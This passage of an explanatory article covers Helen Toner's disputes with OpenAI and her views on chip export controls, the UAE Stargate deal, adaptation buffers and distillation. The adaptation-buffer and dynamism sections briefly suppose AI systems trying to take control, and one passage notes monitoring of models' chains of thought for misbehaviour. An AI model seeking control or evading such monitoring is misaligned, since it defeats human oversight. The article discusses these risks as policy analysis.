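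At trial, Musk's lawyers used testimony from Toner, Murati and Sutskever to attack Altman's credibility, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). Jurors rejected Musk's claims in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*) because he had sued too late, according to Drew's *Musk Loses OpenAI Lawsuit in Victory for Altman*. The verdict therefore did not settle whether Altman misled his board or whether the directors were right to dismiss him.

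Toner and McCauley had already drawn a broader lesson from the episode in a May 2024 *Economist* essay, where they argued that AI companies must not govern themselves. The essay is the closest long-form counterpart to the resignation post, and it appeared almost a year before *Rising Tide* began.

### The SB 53 subpoenas

Toner's October 2025 post was about OpenAI's treatment of outsiders. California had just passed SB 53, a law that protects whistleblowers and requires developers of frontier models to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to the state. Nathan Calvin, the general counsel of Encode, a nonprofit with three full-time employees, had worked on the bill. On 10 October he wrote on X that while legislators were still debating the bill, a sheriff's deputy had come to his home at dinnertime with a subpoena from OpenAI. He accused the company of using its legal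 fight with Musk as a pretext to intimidate critics.

Toner responded the same day, writing that OpenAI employees sometimes asked how she saw the company now and that it was hard to give a simple answer. She called its work on system cards and on monitoring models' chains of thought for misbehaviour "great", but said "the dishonesty & intimidation tactics in their policy work" were "really not".

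*A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law* (Goldman, 2025) quoted the criticism and mentioned the praise only in general terms. Zvi's *OpenAI #15* reproduced more of the text, including Toner's two examples. The examples make the post more credible as an assessment of OpenAI, because a former director with a grudge would have had little reason to include them.

Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, also objected. He wrote that he was possibly risking his whole career, and that "this doesn't seem great". He agreed that Musk was out to get OpenAI, but thought the company could fight him using public information. He worried most that OpenAI would become "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one". He recalled an earlier scandal over agreements that stopped departing employees from criticizing OpenAI, a mistake the company had acknowledged and corrected.

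This time, chief strategy officer Jason Kwon defended the company's actions. He said Encode had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments and had not fully disclosed its funding, so OpenAI wanted to know whether a competitor was behind it. He called subpoenas a routine way of gathering information. He added that deputies often work part-time delivering legal papers, and that the deputy who served Calvin had phoned him beforehand to arrange a time.

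Kwon also published the list of documents OpenAI had requested, which weakened his case. Several requests were about Musk, but one covered all documents and communications concerning SB 53 and its potential impact on OpenAI. Kwon replied that lawyers usually start with broad wording and negotiate it down. That may explain the word "all", but not why OpenAI asked about a state transparency bill in a dispute with Musk.

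His explanation also fits other subpoena recipients poorly. Michael Page, a former litigator who had worked at OpenAI, named three subpoenaed groups that had filed no brief in Musk's case: LASST, the Midas Project and Eko. All three had campaigned against OpenAI's plan to restructure as a for-profit company. Page had worked with several of the groups on a letter opposing that plan, so he is not neutral. He accepted that OpenAI had a right to relevant evidence about Musk, but said the requests were far too broad. Kwon answered that the Midas Project had backed Musk's opposition to the restructuring, but by that standard almost anyone who opposed the plan could come under suspicion.

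It is harder to establish whether OpenAI meant to intimidate anyone. Timothy Lee, a journalist who had covered such cases for 20 years, said he had never heard of a company behaving this way. But he thought OpenAI might simply have hired aggressive lawyers and failed to supervise them. Either way, a three-person nonprofit would still have to pay for a lawyer.

Toner's charge of dishonesty depends more on how one describes OpenAI's lobbying. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, wrote that the company had "worked to improve" SB 53, and Kwon said it had not opposed the bill. Yet OpenAI had asked Governor Gavin Newsom to treat companies as compliant if they had signed a safety agreement with a federal agency or joined certain international frameworks. Kwon described this as harmonizing standards, while Calvin thought it could have exempted OpenAI from the main requirements. The request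 was at least an attempt to narrow the bill, which readers would not have guessed from Lehane's statement.

Toner had faced similar pressure herself. She told the *Journal* that during the 2023 crisis an OpenAI lawyer warned her that she would breach her legal duties as a director if she did not resign immediately. She called that an intimidation tactic too. The experience may have made her quicker to believe Calvin, but the main evidence for his complaint is OpenAI's own list of requests.

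### The proposed merger with Anthropic

In November 2025 Toner used X to dispute testimony from Sutskever's deposition, which had become public. The deposition included his account of talks about merging OpenAI with Anthropic, held the weekend after Altman's dismissal. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and his sister Daniela had left senior roles at OpenAI in 2020. Drew noted in *An OpenAI Founder Discusses Anthropic Merger Talks, Internal Beefs in Deposition* that a merger could have put Dario in charge of the company he had left.

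Toner's reply appears in Marketing AI Institute's *OpenAI’s Bombshell Deposition*. She wrote that she "wasn't the one who made the board <> Anthropic call happen". She also disagreed with Sutskever's recollection that the other directors were supportive of a merger. The article's summary of his testimony is misleading, because he did not identify her as the person who suggested the idea. The transcript is less definite:

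| Question | Sutskever's deposition | Toner's account |
|---|---|---|
| Who made contact? | He did not know whether Toner approached Anthropic or Anthropic approached her | She did not make the call happen |
| Did the other directors support a merger? | They were "a lot more supportive" than he was, and none was unsupportive | She disputes that they were supportive |
| What was Toner's position? | As he recalled, she was the most supportive | She thought it "an option worth considering" |

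On the first question, the two accounts may conflict less than they appear to. In both of Sutskever's versions, the contact went through Toner, and he remembered her telling the board about the proposal. She denied making the call happen. Both would be largely right if someone at Anthropic contacted her and another director then arranged the call.

Toner said in her video deposition, which jurors watched in May 2026, that a merger was worth considering. She described it as one of a "set of difficult options", and said the board had also discussed making Amodei chief executive of OpenAI. Her testimony does not show enthusiasm for the merger, but it is consistent with Sutskever's statement that none of the directors was against it. Sutskever, who said he was "very unhappy" about the proposal, could easily have mistaken a willingness to discuss it for support.

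At the trial, Sutskever confirmed that the talks took place and said he was "not excited" about a merger, Reuters reported. In November 2023, a single unnamed source said the directors had approached Amodei about a merger and about replacing Altman, and that he had declined, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI board spoke with Anthropic about possible merger*. Sutskever remembered the talks as extremely brief and thought they ended because of practical obstacles that Anthropic raised.

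Who started the merger talks matters because, if Toner had arranged them and pushed hardest for a merger, Altman's dismissal would look more like an attempt to hand OpenAI to a competitor. OpenAI's lawyer was suggesting this. Just before asking about the merger, she had Sutskever confirm a chain of connections from Toner to Anthropic. Toner once worked at Open Philanthropy, Holden Karnofsky had been associated with it, and he is married to Daniela Amodei. The lawyer also brought up Toner's paper. The connections alone don't show that the dismissal was such an attempt, and Sutskever had his own reasons for wanting Altman removed.

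Toner does not usually comment on such details. In spring 2025 she told The Cognitive Revolution that she still had confidentiality obligations as a former director, and that lawyers might compare her statements for minor discrepancies. She had waited until OpenAI released its reasoning models before denying a report that a research breakthrough called Q* had prompted the dismissal. She said the story was "totally false". Her caution has some basis. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in September 2026 over an alleged agreement to slow AI development, and based their complaint on the companies' public statements.

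Toner and Sutskever agree that the board discussed a merger. They disagree about who set up the call and how favorably the other directors viewed the idea, and neither account has been corroborated. D'Angelo and McCauley could address both points, and the Amodeis, who were on the call, would presumably know who arranged it.

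## China, chip exports and the spread of dangerous capabilities

CSET did early research on how access to chips affects AI progress and helped build the case for American export controls. Toner has been less sure about the controls than this work might suggest. She has explained why mainly in interviews, essays and Senate testimony, so her recorded views on chips are fuller and more guarded than her posts about OpenAI.

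Export controls require companies to get a licence before selling certain goods to certain countries. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales of its most advanced AI chips to China. Nvidia, the leading designer of such chips, complied by developing the H800, a degraded version of its H100, as Gregory Allen told the House science committee. The Biden administration banned Nvidia's special China chips a year later. In 2025 the Trump administration began requiring licences for a later one, the H20, and Nvidia expected to lose $5.5 billion, according to CSET's *Is It Too Late to Slow China’s AI Development?* (2025). That December the administration said it would allow some advanced chips to go to China, Vandenbroeck notes, but the policy tightened again on 16 November 2026. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* explains that Chinese developers had been renting American chips in overseas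 data centres, and the new rule closes that loophole. It also adds licence requirements for five countries from which chips might easily reach China. Licences to sell China the H200, which is more powerful than the H20, remain in place.

Other controls cover the machines and software used to make chips, and Toner considers these the sounder part of the policy. In September 2025 she told the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours that any control should be judged by what the buyer will do instead. Refusing to sell a country light bulbs, for example, is pointless because someone else will. But a single Dutch company makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines needed for the most advanced chips, and no competitor could easily replace it. Without those machines, China stays dependent on American chips. Toner thinks the argument over chips has distracted officials from enforcing the equipment controls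 properly.

### DeepSeek and the price already paid

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a cheap reasoning model that beat OpenAI's o1 on several benchmarks. DeepSeek had bought its Nvidia chips before the Biden administration banned their export to China, so R1 was weak evidence for some observers' conclusion that the controls had failed. R1 also cost more than it appeared to. The figure of $5.576 million for DeepSeek's training covers one successful run, at an assumed $2 per chip per hour. Allen pointed out that it omits hundreds of earlier experiments, later fine-tuning and the cost of running the model.

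In an interview with *Fortune*, Toner called DeepSeek "a fast follower, not leading the pack" (Goldman, 2025, *OpenAI ex–board member Helen Toner says revoking ban on Nvidia AI chip exports*). She had "mixed feelings" about the controls and considered it an open question whether they were wise, but said that revoking them would be a "huge victory" for China. She argued that the United States had already made China acutely aware that chips were strategic and given companies around the world a reason to avoid American components. With that harm already done, reversing the policy made no sense to her.

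This argument is closer to the opposite of the sunk-cost fallacy, though it can sound like that fallacy, in which people persist with a bad project because of what they have already spent on it. Harm that lifting the controls can't undo should play no part in the decision, and China would be unlikely to forget that America had cut it off once. The argument is weaker for harm that recurs. Each year, Nvidia loses sales and Chinese customers have a reason to buy from Huawei, its main Chinese competitor. The benefits of the controls still need to outweigh this recurring harm.

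### The case for selling chips

The best argument for selling chips like the H20 starts from these recurring costs. Nvidia's Jensen Huang and others argue that tighter controls speed up China's move to self-reliance, while sales keep it dependent on American technology. Sales also take customers away from Huawei. Because the H20 is weaker than the chips American companies use, the United States gives up less by selling it. In *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, Wessner (2026) likewise argues that controls can delay China but can't secure lasting American leadership.

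Beijing's behaviour lends this some support. In 2025 it blocked purchases of the Nvidia chips that Washington was debating whether to sell. If the Chinese government thinks its industry gains from going without American chips, withholding them may help China. Toner suspected that Beijing was bargaining instead, and noted that American politicians had responded by becoming keener to sell.

Somala argues in *Ban the H20* that a weaker chip is not necessarily safe. Reasoning models depend heavily on inference, the computing done when a trained model answers a question, and the H20 is suitable for that. The case for selling had also lost some support by late 2026. Emily Harding of the Center for Strategic and International Studies said some policymakers felt misled by the claim that sales would hold back China's chip industry, according to EconoTimes' *Emily Harding says US chip exports to China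 need closer scrutiny* (2026).

Toner told 80,000 Hours that she had not seen good answers on how much the controls help Chinese chipmakers. The Chinese government was already pouring hundreds of billions of dollars into the industry before the 2022 controls, and the industry was struggling anyway, so the extra push may have been small. Rhodium Group's projections help to show how much depends on this. They compare the computing power installed in the United States with the total available to Chinese companies in 2030:

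| American policy | US lead if Chinese chip production grows slowly | US lead if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Let Chinese companies rent chips through American cloud providers | 5 times | 3 times |
| Enforce the controls strictly and end H200 sales | 17 times | 5 times |

If Huang is right that strict controls turn slow growth into fast growth, the American lead in 2030 would be fivefold under either policy. Strict enforcement would still produce a larger lead in 2027, at 12 times rather than 7. On these figures, strict controls do at least as well as looser ones, even under the assumption least favourable to them.

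That settles the matter only if the goal is a lead in computing power, and Toner complains that officials keep changing the goal. They first justified the controls by citing China's military and its human rights abuses, although drones and facial recognition don't need giant data centres. They then said they wanted to limit China's ability to build very advanced AI, which she thinks makes the most sense. David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, later defined winning as a larger share of the chip market, which would make every sale to China a win.

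### Chips for the Emirates

In May 2025 OpenAI and its partners launched Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt computing cluster on a planned five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi. Quartz reported that the wider deal could give the United Arab Emirates up to 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* presents the project as part of a programme "rooted in democratic values". Toner responded in June with an essay whose subtitle refers to the "shameless spin" around the project.

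She made her case at length in the September interview, noting that the Emirates ban political parties, hold mass trials of dissidents and persecute their families. She could imagine a deal that served democracy by giving people uncensored access to ChatGPT. But she recalled that an OpenAI executive said more or less "we'll see" when a journalist asked whether the company would build the country's limits on speech into the product.

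Toner rejected the argument, made by supporters of the Gulf deals, that China will sell the chips if America doesn't. The Middle East Institute, for example, warns of a vacuum that China "will be quick to fill". Toner replied that China doesn't have nearly enough chips to do so. It was struggling to meet demand at home and could not match an offer of hundreds of thousands of next-generation chips. ChinaTalk adds that every chip China sent to the Gulf would be one fewer for its own companies. Toner also warned against judging Chinese capacity by Huawei's best products, because Huawei had used a front company to get TSMC, the Taiwanese firm that makes the most advanced chips, to manufacture parts for it despite the controls.

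Toner's reply refutes the claim that China could have made the same offer in 2025. It is weaker against the claim that China could make a smaller offer, or make one in 2030 after several years of fast growth in Chinese production. It also doesn't show that the deal was bad, and she didn't say it was. The Gulf has land and energy, while American developers struggle with permits and an overloaded grid. She thought there might be few drawbacks if the data centres were fully under American control, like American military bases.

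The danger grows with the Emirati government's share of the chips. Toner worries that technology will leak to China. G42, the main Emirati partner, once held a stake in ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. The Foundation for American Innovation also recounts an American intelligence finding that G42 allegedly gave Huawei technology that the Chinese military later used in missiles. Toner also worries that computing power will strengthen a royal family whose priority is to keep ruling.

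Readers on Hacker News asked why her essay singled out OpenAI when Oracle and Cisco were also partners and had sold to such governments for decades. Others replied that OpenAI had invited the criticism by calling the project good for democracy. That answer seems fair for an essay about spin, but less so for one about the deal itself.

In 2026 the comparison with military bases became apt in another way, because data centres came under attack. Iranian drones struck Amazon data centres in the Emirates and Bahrain on 1 March, Small Wars Journal (2026) reported, and a month later an Iranian general threatened the Stargate campus. Toner had not named physical attack among the main risks.

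### Adaptation buffers

In April 2025, Toner wrote a thread on X and an essay about the misuse of AI by terrorists and other bad actors, a separate problem from holding back a rival state, which is the aim of chip controls. She mainly criticized Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, the founder of Scale AI. They had proposed a nonproliferation strategy that would track advanced chips, secure the files containing dangerous models, and add safeguards to the models.

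In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner accepts most of the premises behind nonproliferation. AI may soon make it much easier to attack infrastructure or release a new pathogen, somebody will try, and one success could kill millions. She objects because the cost of matching any given level of ability falls very quickly once a model has reached it, even as the cost of training the best model keeps rising. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often be done on a high-end laptop only a couple of years later. A government can therefore monitor the frontier, where developers need enormous resources, but it can't permanently contain a fixed capability such as helping a novice to make smallpox.

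She illustrates this with uranium. If the amount needed for a bomb kept falling, inspectors would at first only have to watch large stockpiles and enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch anyone with a big enough plot of land, because soil naturally contains traces of uranium. The inspections would become both more invasive and less effective.

Her alternative is to use the delay before a capability spreads, which she calls an adaptation buffer. The buffer begins when tests on frontier models give a clear warning. At first only a few companies have such models, but then costs fall and someone releases an equivalent that anyone can download. Toner thought the buffer had already begun in biology, because OpenAI had reported that its models were "on the cusp" of helping novices create known biological threats. Before the capability spreads, governments and companies can screen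 orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment, and build the capacity to detect outbreaks and produce vaccines quickly. Attackers who later get the capability should then find it harder to use, and should do less damage.

People can lengthen a buffer by forecasting the danger earlier or by delaying its spread. Toner supports keeping new frontier models private for some months or years, but she rejects trying to contain them indefinitely. She found that many supporters of nonproliferation, when pressed, also wanted only a short delay. She suspected that they were more worried about AI taking over and talked about terrorists because that sounded more respectable.

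Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues had already made the general case for reducing the harm that a capability does at a given level of spread in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024). Toner added a deadline. She admits that it may be too short, particularly if several threats arrive at once or someone finds a way to make models already in circulation much better at hacking. She also doubts that adaptation would work against AI systems that are trying to take control.

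### Dynamism and stasis

In May 2025, Toner made a broader criticism of the AI safety community in a post and an essay, using terms from Virginia Postrel's 1998 book *The Future and Its Enemies*. Postrel contrasts dynamism, a world of constant creation, discovery and competition, with stasis, which values stability and control.

The AI safety advocates Toner knows tend to adopt gadgets early and like long-shot bets, though critics often call such advocates anti-technology or afraid of risk. In *We're Arguing About AI Safety Wrong*, Toner (2025) suggests that critics are instead reacting to a taste for stasis. Her examples include nonproliferation, the assumption that fewer leading AI projects would be better, and the brief enthusiasm in 2023 for licensing the training of frontier models. She helped organize two workshops on licensing that year, where participants concluded that it was not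 feasible.

Toner is most critical of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis". Bostrom imagines that some future invention might destroy civilization by default, and that only constant worldwide surveillance could prevent it. Toner answers that many inventions will be dangerous only in some social conditions, so treating them all as the worst case would be a mistake. She rejects Bostrom's solution but has no other for an invention that really is that dangerous, and she concedes that it would probably doom humanity.

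In the essay, Toner also tells the critics that an AI takeover would end dynamism, and so would a small group that used AI to seize power. She says she doesn't really have solutions, but she lists some policies that fit, such as transparency, outside audits and open models. For the most advanced models, she would still allow some "precautionary friction" before an open release.

### Analysis: are chip controls consistent with rejecting nonproliferation?

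Toner answers that the two policies have different targets. Export controls can't stop someone from stacking eight chips in a basement, but they might limit how many organizations can assemble hundreds of thousands of them. The rest of the answer is an inference from her premises.

Her distinction holds up fairly well. The Knight First Amendment Institute observes that nuclear nonproliferation was enormously costly but somewhat enforceable, because weapons depend on enriched uranium. Large clusters of advanced chips are a similar physical bottleneck, but a model that anyone can download is not.

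The two targets overlap over time, since today's frontier capability becomes next year's fixed one. DeepSeek followed o1 within months and published its model openly, so a control that slows DeepSeek down also delays the spread of whatever its models can do. Chip controls are therefore a mild form of nonproliferation, which is the kind Toner accepts because it provides more time.

The expansion of the controls is harder to reconcile with her views. Washington began with the best chips, went on to weaker ones, and now regulates rented chips and sales to third countries. That looks a little like the early stages of her uranium story. Licensing is also a clear case of stasis in Postrel's sense, because sellers have to justify themselves to officials. So far, though, the rules apply to companies dealing in data-centre hardware, not to people with laptops. If a modest number of ordinary chips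 were ever enough to train a frontier model, Toner's reasoning would count against the controls as well. The International Center for Law & Economics thinks the main task is already shifting from denying adversaries computing power to protecting systems against misuse. Toner can support both aims while frontier training remains this expensive.

### Distillation and China's position in 2026

By 2026 American officials were worried that Chinese companies could also catch up through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Companies routinely do this with their own models, but Anthropic reported that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 accounts and 16 million interactions to distill Claude. Distillation is also relevant to adaptation buffers because it helps make existing capabilities cheaper to copy.

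Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, accepted that the evidence of distillation is strong, but thought distillation was unlikely to be the main reason Chinese companies keep up. It mostly supplies training data and can't reproduce a whole model. She told senators that Chinese researchers are innovative, and that a policy that assumes otherwise would be mistaken. She wanted the Justice Department to clarify antitrust rules so that American companies could work together to defend themselves. She opposed measures aimed at distillation alone, which might restrict legitimate products or divert effort from detecting cyberattacks.

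This was a moderate position at a hearing titled "Stealth Stealing". An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai took the hearing as a signal that Washington would aim further controls and sanctions at models and algorithms. In the United States, Nathan Lambert also urged caution in Interconnects' *The distillation panic*. Toner has endorsed the project he runs to promote American open models. But the pressure kept growing. After Moonshot released Kimi K3 in the summer, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions over distillation, according to the Trivium China Podcast.

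Toner has revised her estimate of China's lag in AI more than once. In 2023 she co-wrote an article that put it at two to three years. DeepSeek then surprised her by following OpenAI's o1 after, by her count, three months. By September 2025 she put the lag at six to twelve months, since no Chinese company had yet matched OpenAI's o3. She added that such comparisons are murky, partly because OpenAI sells a finished product with tools while Chinese companies often release only the model.

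"Fast follower" was still a good description in 2026. Semafor judged in July that export controls had kept China from building full frontier models but had not prevented efficient ones. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, wrote that China's deficit in computing power was large and growing, and that developers try to overcome it through smuggling, rented chips, espionage and distillation. The Chinese scholar Xiao emphasizes in *US-China AI race must strike a balance between security and openness* that benchmark gaps have narrowed further, especially in applied and multilingual tasks. These accounts are compatible, because a company can nearly match a rival on a benchmark and still lack the chips to serve many users or run as many experiments.

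Tao (2026), in *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*, cites a CNBC report that tighter access to Nvidia chips and limits on distillation could widen the gap through 2027. A wider gap would be useful evidence on whether the chip controls were wise, a question Toner left open in January 2025. But if both measures take effect together, it will be hard to tell how much of the widening is due to the chip restrictions.
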